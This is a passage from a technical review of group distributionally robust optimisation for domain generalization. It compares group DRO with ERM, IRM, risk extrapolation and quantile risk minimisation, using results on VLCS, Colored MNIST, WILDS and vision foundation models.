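### Label noise in VLCS and PACS

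These experiments could explain results on the image benchmarks only if the benchmark domains differ in label noise. They do on VLCS, where *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) found relatively clean labels in Caltech101 and much noisier ones in LabelMe and SUN09. Most of the noise comes from objects that the single label leaves out. PACS has the same type of noise. Piratla and colleagues also expect label quality to vary by region in two satellite datasets from WILDS.

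The VLCS finding supports the earlier conjecture that LabelMe dominates group DRO's training when SUN09 is held out, the case where group DRO lost the most accuracy under training-domain validation. But when VOC2007 is held out, the training data includes both noisy collections, and group DRO beat ERM by about 2 points in both DomainBed releases. Unequal noise alone therefore doesn't predict where group DRO will lose accuracy.

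In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) added wrong labels to the training domains of four DomainBed datasets and selected models with the oracle rule. The table gives average held-out accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM, 10% noise | Group DRO, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | Group DRO, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.0% | 75.1% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| PACS | 82.0% | 82.4% | 74.5% | 74.7% |
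| Office-Home | 62.2% | 61.3% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 52.1% | 51.8% | 48.5% | 50.6% |

The eight differences between group DRO and ERM average almost exactly zero, so added noise doesn't hurt group DRO more than ERM here. But Qiao and Low used the same noise rate in every training domain, so their experiment doesn't test the explanation. With five classes, 10% wrong labels raise the lowest reachable loss on otherwise clear images from 0 to about 0.46, and 25% raise it to 0.91. The group weights depend only on differences in loss between domains, so raising every domain's loss by the same amount doesn't change them.

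Uniform noise again hurt both methods on Waterbirds, but much more severely. At 10% noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% for ERM and from 84.9% to 61.9% for group DRO. The drops were probably so large because the rare groups are small. Flipping the labels of 10% of the 3,498 landbirds on land mislabels about 350 of them as waterbirds on land, far more than the 56 real ones.

A direct test on VLCS would add noise to one domain, such as Caltech101, and check whether group DRO shifts weight to that domain and performs worse than ERM. The noise would have to be heavy, since *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) found comparable accuracy on VLCS with and without added noise.

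### Outliers and incomparable losses

Two recent studies outside image classification report the group weights, which the image studies leave out. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained speech recognisers on sets of languages, using a loss that tends to be higher for longer recordings. Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best. In one set, nearly all the weight stayed on a single language for long periods. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the average error in all 14 settings and the worst language's error in 7. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, used group DRO to train a small language model on mathematics, code and instruction following. A brief spike in the code loss raised the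 weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high after code was no longer the worst domain. Their remedy compares each domain's loss with the lowest value it has reached so far, a measure that resembles regret.

The evidence is more mixed for related methods that give extra weight to individual examples with high losses. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, tested two of them on data about reoffending and found them unstable and worse than ERM. Both became stable and overtook ERM after Zhai removed 1,000 high-loss examples, but deteriorated again when he flipped 20% of the remaining labels. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), however, reports that extra weight on high-loss images still helped on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% label noise. It attributes this to mislabelled images having erratic losses, so that they do not dominate the selection from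 one epoch to the next. This is unlikely to protect group DRO, because averaging over a whole domain turns many erratic losses into one that is steadily high.

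## Colored MNIST: a test domain outside the training mixtures

When one of the three Colored MNIST domains is held out, group DRO classifies only 10% of its images correctly, although guessing would get 50%. That domain lies outside every mixture of the other two, and the group DRO objective covers only such mixtures. Unequal label noise can also harm group DRO, but it can't explain this failure because every domain has the same share of wrong labels.

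Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognises every digit matches the labels 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the given label, right or wrong, in 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. The dataset is still used as a diagnostic. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps the 25% label noise and also rotates the digits by a different angle in each domain.

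A classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape have these error rates:

| Classifier | First domain | Second domain | Third domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the third domain is held out, the worst training error is 20% for colour and 25% for shape, so Group DRO chooses colour and is wrong 90% of the time on the third domain. When either of the other domains is held out, training includes the third, where colour is wrong 90% of the time. Reversing the colour rule still gives a worst training error of at least 80%, so Group DRO chooses shape and should reach about 75% accuracy on the held-out domain.

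ERM makes the same choices. Averaged over the first two domains, colour has an error of 15%, lower than shape's 25%. On the other two pairs of domains, both colour rules have an average error of at least 45%, so ERM chooses shape.

### What DomainBed measured

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's July 2020 results match this arithmetic. The table gives held-out accuracy for ERM, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is Arjovsky and colleagues' own method and is explained later in this section.

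| Selection rule | Method | First domain | Second domain | Third domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| | Group DRO | 72.7% | 73.1% | 10.0% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| | Group DRO | 36.7% | 49.9% | 10.2% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
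| | Group DRO | 73.3% | 72.9% | 37.4% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

Training-domain validation would not select a model that does well on the third domain, even if training produced one. On validation images from the first two domains, a colour classifier scores 85% and a shape classifier 75%, so the rule selects the colour classifier. None of the nine methods in the 2020 release got above 10.5% on the third domain under this rule. The problem persists in *Moment Alignment* (2025), where ERM and three other methods score between 10.0% and 10.6%.

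Leave-one-domain-out selection also lowers accuracy on the first two domains, probably because it favours models that have learned very little. When the first domain is the test domain, the rule trains one model on the second domain and scores it on the third, then does the reverse. Each model learns a colour rule that fails on the other domain, so they average about 15%. A setting under which the network learns nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects it. This would explain why so many of the accuracies under this rule are close to 50%.

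Under the oracle rule, group DRO beats ERM on the third domain by 7.4 points, or 3.9 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. But group DRO's accuracy is only 37.4%, which is worse than guessing. IRM reaches 65.2% under the same rule, which shows that DomainBed's networks can learn to rely mostly on shape. Model selection therefore accounts for most of IRM's failure on this domain, but not for group DRO's, since none of group DRO's searches produced a good model.

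Group DRO may do slightly better than ERM because its model relies less on colour. When colour and shape indicate different classes, the ERM model that minimises cross-entropy with unlimited data from the first two domains gives the class indicated by colour a probability of 65%. Group DRO's best model gives it 57%, because it fits the second domain, where colour is less reliable. Both models still follow colour on every image, so both score 10% on the third domain, although group DRO's loss there is lower (1.17 compared with 1.38). Because group DRO's model is closer to switching to shape, small imperfections in training may make it follow shape on some images.

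### The guarantee stops at the mixtures

In any mixture of the first two domains, colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of images, so a colour classifier is wrong at most 20% of the time. Group DRO's guarantee covers only these mixtures. Matching the third domain's 10% would require a weight of 8 on the second domain and −7 on the first, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. With the same weights, the colour classifier's error on the third domain is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. Group DRO excludes this combination because its weights can't be negative.

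Minimising regret instead of loss doesn't solve the problem. The colour classifier reaches the lowest achievable errors on the first two domains, 10% and 20%, so its regret is zero on both. The shape classifier's regrets are 15 and 5 percentage points, so minimax regret favours colour even more clearly than group DRO does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result about minimising the largest domain loss after subtracting any fixed baseline from each. Under some technical conditions, the solution is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of the training losses, with no negative weights.

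Outside the mixtures, the loss may have no upper limit at all. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, a variable X₁ influences the target Y, and Y in turn influences X₂. The two training domains have noise variances σ² of 10 and 20, and the best prediction of Y in each is

(X₁ + σ²X₂) / (σ² + 1).

Training on any mixture of the two therefore puts between 91% and 95% of the weight on X₂. If some outside cause sets X₂ to one million in a new domain, the predictions will be off by more than 900,000. A model that uses only X₁ would be unaffected.

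### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM is designed to learn a representation of the data for which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. It should therefore rely on features whose relationship to the label is the same across those domains. In Colored MNIST, shape meets this criterion and colour does not, because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second.

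The practical version minimises

sum over domains e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (gradient of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ],

where Φ is the model's output, R_e is its loss on domain e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w scales the model's confidence up or down. If a domain's gradient is zero, a small change in confidence would not lower the loss there. A colour classifier can't have a zero gradient in both domains, because the first calls for more confidence than the second. A shape classifier can.

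The IRM penalty offers less protection than its definition suggests. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) construct a model that incurs almost no penalty because it matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. On other inputs it matches ERM, and these inputs make up almost all of a test domain that is far enough from the training domains. In DomainBed, IRM averaged 66.0% over the seven datasets under training-domain validation, compared with 67.0% for ERM.

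### Risk extrapolation

Another approach keeps the worst-case objective and allows the negative weights that group DRO rules out. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call it minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx). The weights still sum to one, but each can go as low as a chosen limit λ_min. For m training domains, the objective to minimise is

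(1 − mλ_min) × (largest R_e) + λ_min × (sum of all R_e).

Setting λ_min to zero gives group DRO. With the first two domains of Colored MNIST and λ_min = −7, the objective is 15 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.30 = 0.90 for colour and 15 × 0.25 − 7 × 0.50 = 0.25 for shape, which equal their errors on the third domain. Much less extrapolation is enough to make the objective lower for shape than for colour. Any λ_min below −0.5 does so, because the objective then covers domains in which colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

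Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It minimises

(sum of all R_e) + β × (variance of the R_e),

where β controls how strongly training pushes the losses towards equality. A colour classifier has errors of 10% and 20%, while a shape classifier has 25% on both, so a large enough β favours shape although its total error is higher. They trained each method on the first two domains and tested it on the third:

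| Method | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the third domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These figures include results tuned on the test domain. Under DomainBed's training-domain validation, the advantage disappears, with V-REx averaging 52.1% over the three held-out domains of Colored MNIST and ERM averaging 52.0%. On VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, V-REx stays within 0.8 points of ERM.

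Extrapolation needs two assumptions that group DRO does not. The first is that new domains differ from the training domains in the same way as the training domains differ from each other, only more so. If colour matched the label in 85% of images in both training domains, a colour classifier would have the same error in each, and V-REx would have no reason to drop it. (Quantile risk minimisation, the subject of a later section, instead treats domains as draws from a distribution.)

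The second assumption is that the domains are about equally noisy. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between a domain the model has yet to learn and one with noise that no model can remove. It may therefore make predictions worse on a clean domain to match a noisy one, and it did poorly in their tests with unequal noise. Colored MNIST suits the method because the label noise is 25% in every domain. On a benchmark such as VLCS, where label quality differs between collections, equalising the losses could do harm.

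### Searching for the worst plausible domain

Extrapolation methods use the training domains to infer what might change, but a practitioner may already know this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a method that learns to recolour digits, such as turning a red 5 green, and uses the recoloured images to make the classifier's predictions less dependent on colour. Under leave-one-domain-out selection, this method averages 68.5% accuracy over the three held-out domains, compared with 32.2% for group DRO in the July 2020 results.

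Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use such knowledge to calculate how badly a classifier could do. Their method starts from a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which others and which of these influences may change in a new domain. It then searches all the data-generating processes that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one on which the classifier has the highest error. On Colored MNIST, they let only the process that assigns colours change. For classifiers trained on the first two domains, the worst-case errors were:

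| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Trained on greyscale images | 25% |

Colour matches the label in 10% of images in the benchmark's third domain, but it might never match in a plausible new domain. ERM's worst-case error can therefore exceed its 90% error in DomainBed. The gap between worst-case and DomainBed error is larger for IRM, whose error on the third domain was only 35% under oracle selection. A harder test domain can't explain all of that gap, because a model with 35% error when colour matches the label in 10% of images can have at most 39% error when it never matches. The two IRM models must also differ, and DomainBed chose its model using images from the test domain.

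Jalaldoust and colleagues also turn the search into a training method, causal robust optimisation. Each round generates data from the worst domain for the current classifier, adds it to a collection, and trains a new classifier to minimise its largest error on any domain in the collection. In their run, the first generated domain linked green almost perfectly to one class, and the next classifier relied on colour. The second domain reversed the link. A classifier trained on both domains had to use shape, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible.

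The training step in each round has the same objective as group DRO. Only the groups differ, so this objective can produce the right classifier on this dataset if the groups include a domain with reversed colours. However, the method uses a causal diagram that specifies that colour may change, and group DRO lacks this information. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore caution against a direct comparison.

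### When the reversed colours appear in training

Piratla and colleagues tested a version of Colored MNIST whose training data include both colour patterns. In all but about 50 of the 50,000 training images, one class is red and the other is blue, and in the rest the colours are reversed. The test set contains equal numbers from both groups, so it is a mixture of the training groups, but in very different proportions.

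| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 0% |
| ERM with fixed group weights | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 48.5% |
| Common gradient descent | 78.6% | 65.6% |

A colour classifier misclassifies only 0.1% of the training images, so ERM gains little from learning shape. But the same classifier misclassifies every image in the reversed group, which gives it the highest possible worst-group error, so group DRO learns to rely less on colour. The improvement is large but unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points over three runs. Group DRO's lead over fixed weights here is much larger than its lead over balanced data on Waterbirds or CelebA.

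The reversed group must be labelled as a group as well as present in the data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, consider omitting one group from the group DRO objective while ERM trains on all groups. They prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either ERM's solution is also optimal for the reduced objective, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. The proof uses the fact that any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must have a higher loss than ERM on some group, since otherwise its average loss would be lower than ERM's.

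The three domains of the original Colored MNIST illustrate the second outcome. Averaged over all three, classifying by colour gives an error of 40% and classifying by shape gives 25%, so ERM learns to use shape. If group DRO's objective leaves out the third domain, it learns to use colour and has an error of 90% there, compared with ERM's 25%. Gourabathina and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with conflicting misleading cues. Group DRO's accuracy on the omitted group was 6 to 40 points lower than ERM's in all 12 settings they tabulated.

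The theorem has limited relevance to held-out domains because, in its setting, ERM trains on the group that group DRO ignores. In DomainBed, neither method trains on the held-out domain, and both get 10% accuracy on the third domain of Colored MNIST.

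## WILDS: new hospitals, countries and satellite regions

WILDS tests group DRO on domains that differ for real reasons, such as a new hospital or a later year, whereas the colours in Colored MNIST follow a rule that researchers invented and then reversed. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) chose ten datasets for *WILDS*, six of them made of images, and included only those on which ERM does much worse after the shift than without it. Group DRO scores below ERM on nine of the ten. Two of the image datasets, PovertyMap and FMoW, are scored on worst-case performance, so a lower score there can't be explained by group DRO sacrificing average performance to improve the worst case.

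### Four image tasks

Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain their slides differently. Koh and colleagues picked the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive as the test domain.

PovertyMap has satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, from which a model predicts an index of household assets. Koh and colleagues compute the correlation between the predicted and actual index separately for urban and rural villages, and use the lower of the two as the model's score.

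In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions.

iWildCam resembles DomainBed's Terra Incognita but has hundreds of wildlife cameras instead of four. Its score is macro F1. For each of 182 classes (181 species and "empty"), F1 combines the share of the class's photographs that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. Macro F1 averages the results, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

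| Dataset | Groups for group DRO | New at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | 1 hospital | Average accuracy |
| PovertyMap | 13–14 countries | 4–5 countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| FMoW | 11 years | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 48 cameras | Macro F1 |

Selecting models by average accuracy on the training domains may help explain Group DRO's results on DomainBed, but it can't explain its results on WILDS. Koh and colleagues instead chose when to stop training by the official score on another set of unseen domains, such as a fourth hospital, so the selection rule matched the test.

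### Which gaps exceed the noise

Piratla and colleagues tested common gradient descent (CGD), which favours groups whose gradients also help the others, against ERM and group DRO on Camelyon17, PovertyMap, FMoW and a text task, CivilComments. Their figures for ERM and group DRO match those of Koh and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they apparently come from the same runs and aren't an independent replication. The CGD scores are new and fall between those of ERM and group DRO on all four datasets.

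The table gives Koh and colleagues' results, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. It also includes their two other image datasets, RxRx1 and GlobalWheat. In RxRx1, the model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, in new batches of experiments. In GlobalWheat, it finds wheat heads in fields in new countries. The last column divides each gap by its standard error, √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and n is the number of runs.

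| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Runs | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 10 | 0.6 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 5 | 1.6 |
| FMoW | 32.3% (1.3) | 30.8% (0.8) | 3 | 1.7 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 3 | 5.0 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% (0.4) | 23.0% (0.3) | 3 | 24 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2% (1.8) | 47.9% (2.0) | 3 | 2.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.0% (3.6) | 70.0% (2.0) | 5 | 7.6 |

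A gap between two methods is significant at the usual 5% level if it reaches about 2.8 standard errors with three runs of each method, 2.3 with five or 2.1 with ten. Group DRO's losses on iWildCam and RxRx1 and its gain on CivilComments are well above these thresholds. The gaps on Camelyon17, PovertyMap, FMoW and GlobalWheat could be due to chance, although the FMoW gap is larger than either method's spread.

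On Camelyon17, there is little evidence that Group DRO does worse than ERM. It was slightly more accurate on the fourth hospital (85.5% against 84.9%) and less accurate only on the fifth, where accuracy varies widely with the random seed. Koh and colleagues note that some of the trained models do well at the fifth hospital, but that one can't tell which from the training and validation data.

The PovertyMap gap may be more reliable than the spread across its five runs suggests. Each run uses a different split of the countries, so the spread includes differences in difficulty that affect both methods alike. Comparing the methods split by split would remove this shared variation, but that can't be done from the published averages.

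The tuning in all of these comparisons somewhat favours ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM and reused them for group DRO. They fixed group DRO's step size η at 0.01. On FMoW and iWildCam they used no L2 penalty and relied on early stopping to keep the training losses from vanishing.

### Losing on the worst case itself

On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO had somewhat lower average accuracy than ERM but much higher accuracy on the worst group. On FMoW and PovertyMap, it did worse than ERM both overall and on the worst group. Its average accuracy on FMoW's later years was 52.1%, against 53.0% for ERM, and its accuracy in the worst region was also lower. The worst-region gap is clearer on the validation images, from 2013 to 2016, where it is 2.4 points, or about six standard errors. On PovertyMap, group DRO's overall correlation was 0.75,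 against 0.78 for ERM, and the lower of its urban and rural correlations was also below ERM's.

Part of the reason is that the groups in training are not the groups in the score. On FMoW, group DRO protects the worst year, and nothing in its objective refers to regions. Grouping by region seems the obvious repair, but Koh and colleagues' results for single regions suggest that it wouldn't do much:

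| Region | ERM, before 2013 | Group DRO, before 2013 | ERM, 2016 onwards | Group DRO, 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 69.2% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 61.1% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 68.8% | 59.1% | 58.5% |

On new images from the training years, Africa is one of the two easiest regions. Its accuracy drops sharply only in the later period, when it becomes the worst region. If the training losses follow the same order as the accuracies on new images from the training years, group DRO with regions as groups would put its weight on Europe or Asia and give Africa less than an equal share.

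Training on images from the new domains helped far more than any change of objective. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the FMoW training images with images from 2013 onwards, keeping the total the same, ERM's accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. Drawing the PovertyMap training set from all the countries raised the rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60. Both tasks can therefore be learned with the same network and about as many images. The original training sets lack information about the new domains, which no reweighting of the old ones can supply.

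PovertyMap also has a mismatch between its groups, which are countries, and its score, which is the correlation between predicted and measured wealth within the rural or the urban villages. Rural villages are usually harder to predict, but every country contains both kinds, so raising a country's weight raises the weight of both. The training loss, squared error, differs from the score too, because adding the same constant to every prediction increases the squared error but leaves the correlation unchanged. A country can therefore gain weight because of errors that hardly affect the score, or because of noise in its survey data. Piratla and colleagues expect such noise because the relation between household assets and wealth varies from country to country.

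### Many groups, small groups and rare classes

On iWildCam, group DRO does worse than ERM even on new photographs from the training cameras, with a macro F1 of 37.5 against 47.0. This gap is larger than the one on unseen cameras. But group DRO's average accuracy on unseen cameras is 72.7%, against 71.6% for ERM, a difference well within the noise. The loss in macro F1 is therefore concentrated in rare species, as it was on the long-tailed version of Terra Incognita, and probably for the same reason, which is that a camera is too coarse a group to protect them.

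Some cameras also have too few photographs to work well as groups. The number of photographs per camera in the full dataset ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Koh and colleagues' group DRO samples the training cameras equally often. If one pass consists of as many draws as there are training images, each camera supplies about 534 of them. In each pass, the network then sees every photograph from a 10-photograph camera about 53 times, but at most 7% of the photographs from a camera with 8,000. The group weights are applied in addition to this sampling. The network can easily memorise the few backgrounds that are repeated so often, and it sees less of the variety in photographs from the large cameras, which may include many of the rare species.

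A large number of groups can also slow the optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues' convergence bound requires about 76,000 steps for three groups and, under the same assumptions, about 1.5 billion for 243. Training on iWildCam used about 1.6 million examples, so the method has almost no guarantee for 243 cameras, although it has one for three hospitals. The bound doesn't cover deep networks, so this doesn't prove that the weights failed to settle.

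RxRx1 separates the effect of the group weights from that of equal sampling. Its 33 training batches each contain one sample of every treatment, so they are the same size and ERM already samples them almost equally. Group DRO's 6.9-point drop relative to ERM must therefore come mainly from the weights. One possible cause is that the treatments may be harder to tell apart in some of the four human cell types than in others. Another is the number of classes, which may make the losses of the batches differ widely early in training, as on DomainNet. The two image datasets on which group DRO does clearly worse than ERM, RxRx1 and iWildCam, are also the two with the most classes, which fits this explanation. However, no one has published the group weights for either.

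CivilComments, by contrast, has only two classes, toxic and non-toxic online comments, and all of its groups appear in training. The score is the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, each combining a label with a mention of one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Group DRO used four groups, defined by toxicity and whether the comment mentioned Black people, because earlier models had done worst on non-toxic comments that did. As on Waterbirds, the label partly defines the groups, and ERM does poorly on the rarer label.

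Most of group DRO's gain over ERM on CivilComments again comes from balanced sampling. Worst-group accuracy is 56.0% for ERM, 69.2% for ERM that samples toxic and non-toxic comments equally, and 70.0% for group DRO. ERM that samples the four groups equally reaches 66.2%, so group DRO's loss-based weights add 3.8 points when the groups are the same. Group DRO performed similarly when Koh and colleagues used 512 groups, one for each combination of label and identities. Having hundreds of groups is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when there are only two classes and most of the combinations are nearly empty.

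### Vision foundation models

These results date from 2020 and use networks small by current standards, with a single value of η. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Who Needs Labels?* with a 306-million-parameter version of DINOv3, a vision foundation model, which is a network pretrained on a very large and general collection of images. They trained all of its parameters with ERM or group DRO, and tried three values of η on each of four datasets.

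The four datasets are FMoW, iWildCam, the Human Protein Atlas and MIMIC-CXR. The Human Protein Atlas has microscope images of cells in which a fluorescent stain marks one protein. The model must identify which parts of the cell contain the protein, and is scored by macro F1. MIMIC-CXR has chest X-rays with 14 possible findings and no new domain at test time. Its metric is AUROC, the chance (in %) that the model ranks an X-ray with a finding above one without it. The last column of the table shows results for a frozen DINOv3 with a small trained classifier on top.

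| Dataset | Groups | ERM | Group DRO, η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 16 years | 40.5 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 43.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 9.3 | 51.4 |
| Protein Atlas | 35 cell lines | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 42.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 5 view positions | 80.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 75.9 |

This changes the earlier result only on FMoW, where Group DRO now beats ERM in the worst region at every step size, by up to 5.9 points. Gardès and colleagues don't report the spread for these runs, but repeats of their own method on FMoW had a standard deviation of 0.8, so a 5.9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

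The gain is weaker evidence for worst-group training than it seems, because ERM is a weak baseline here. Training the whole network with ERM scored 4.5 points below the frozen model, so it apparently damaged features that were useful for later years. Group DRO's best run is only 1.4 points above the frozen model. Two methods that align the features of training and test images, without any group weights, score about as well, at 45.9% and 46.2%, although they also use unlabelled test images. Grouping by region instead of year gave at most 44.6%, even though the score is measured by region. This agrees with what the older results for Africa suggested.

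On iWildCam, group DRO fell further behind ERM with a stronger network. It trails by 17.3 points at the best step size, η = 0.01, compared with 7.1 in WILDS, and it nearly fails altogether at η = 1. A smaller η might still help, since 0.01 was the lowest value tried. On the other two datasets, group DRO ties with ERM or falls slightly behind.

Recorded facts about an image, which group DRO uses to define the groups for its worst case, can also be useful in other ways. Gardès and colleagues' own method, FINO, adapts the network without task labels, encouraging it to encode some of these facts and discard others, and then trains a small classifier. On FMoW, keeping the subregion and discarding the year raised the score from 48.4% without such guidance to 53.3%. On iWildCam, FINO discards the time of day, and the score rose from 50.0 to 52.9.

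The Protein Atlas can be grouped finely by plate, the batch in which a laboratory prepares and photographs cells, or coarsely by cell line. All the plates in the test set are new, yet group DRO did worse with plates as groups than with cell lines. Its best score was 50.8% with plates and 52.6% with cell lines. At η = 1, it scored 42.3% with plates and 52.5% with cell lines. These are single runs, for which a gap of 1.8 points is small but a gap of 10.2 points is not.

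In principle, grouping by plate should offer more protection than grouping by cell line. Over 99% of plates hold a single cell line, so almost any mixture of cell lines is also a mixture of plates, and a low loss on the worst plate implies a low loss on the worst cell line. But the worst plate is hard to identify, because the training images average only about 76 per plate, compared with 2,700 per cell line. With batches of 64 images, a typical plate would appear in only about one batch in 19, usually with one image. If that image has a loss of 5, perhaps because its label is wrong, the plate's weight grows 148-fold at a step size of η = 1 but by only 5% at η = 0.01. Large steps therefore make plate weights depend heavily on single images, whereas a cell line's loss is averaged over more images.

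A plate can also have a high loss just because its proteins are hard to locate, which has little to do with how the laboratory prepared it. Each plate holds about 25 of the dataset's 14,678 antibodies, the molecules that attach the stain to a protein, so raising the weight of a hard plate narrows training to a few proteins. Each cell line covers far more proteins. But even with cell lines as groups, group DRO scored lower than ERM when only 1% of the labels were used (25.7% versus 29.3%).

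## Two replacements for the worst-group objective: quantile risk and several classifiers

Group DRO can train on only one domain because a single hard domain determines the objective. Minimax regret and common gradient descent address this by comparing the domains' losses differently. Quantile risk minimisation replaces the maximum domain loss with a level of loss that most domains stay below. Multi-expert DRO keeps a maximum but trains a separate classifier for each domain.

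Group DRO can raise its worst-case score by giving up average accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds with Sagawa and colleagues' allowance for small groups, so a higher worst-case score alone doesn't make a replacement better. A new method whose scores fall between those of group DRO with and without the allowance only makes a trade-off that was already possible with group DRO. To improve the trade-off, it has to raise one score without lowering the other, or reach a pair of scores that group DRO can't reach with any settings.

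### A ceiling that most domains stay below

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues assume that training and test domains are random draws from the same distribution, like hospitals picked at random from a national list. A model's loss on a new domain is then a random quantity R. Quantile risk minimisation (QRM) fixes a probability α and looks for the model with the lowest ceiling t that R stays under with that probability:

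min over models f and ceilings t of t, subject to Pr( R(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α.

The lowest such t is the α-quantile of the model's losses. With α = 0.9, the ceiling has to hold in 90% of domains, however high the loss is in the other 10%. With α = 1, the ceiling has to hold in every domain that has any chance of occurring, so it is the worst-case loss. With α = 0.5, it is the median loss. If the median equals the mean for every model, as it does when the losses are distributed symmetrically, minimising the median also minimises the mean.

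Suppose model A has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 on five training domains, and model B has losses of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. Group DRO selects B because its largest loss is lower, although A has the lower loss on four of the five domains. QRM with α = 0.8 selects A because the lowest upper bound that holds on 80% of the domains is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B.

Five observed losses give no information about how much higher the loss might be on a new domain. Eastwood and colleagues therefore replace each loss with a bell curve centred on it and average the curves. By default, each curve has a standard deviation of

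h = (4 / 3m)^0.2 × s,

where m is the number of training domains and s is the standard deviation of their losses. The smoothed distribution extends beyond the largest observed loss, and it extends further when the losses are more spread out.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.58 | 0.98 | A |
| Largest loss (group DRO) | 1.50 | 1.30 | B |
| Smoothed quantile, α = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.95 | A |
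| Smoothed quantile, α = 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.17 | A |
| Smoothed quantile, α = 0.9 | 1.51 | 1.31 | B |
| Smoothed quantile, α = 0.99 | 2.16 | 1.54 | B |

At α = 0.99, the estimate for A is 2.16, well above any of its losses so far. Smoothing also makes the method more sensitive to a single hard domain. A's loss of 1.5 on one domain widens all five of its bell curves, which raises its 80% quantile from 0.5 to 1.09.

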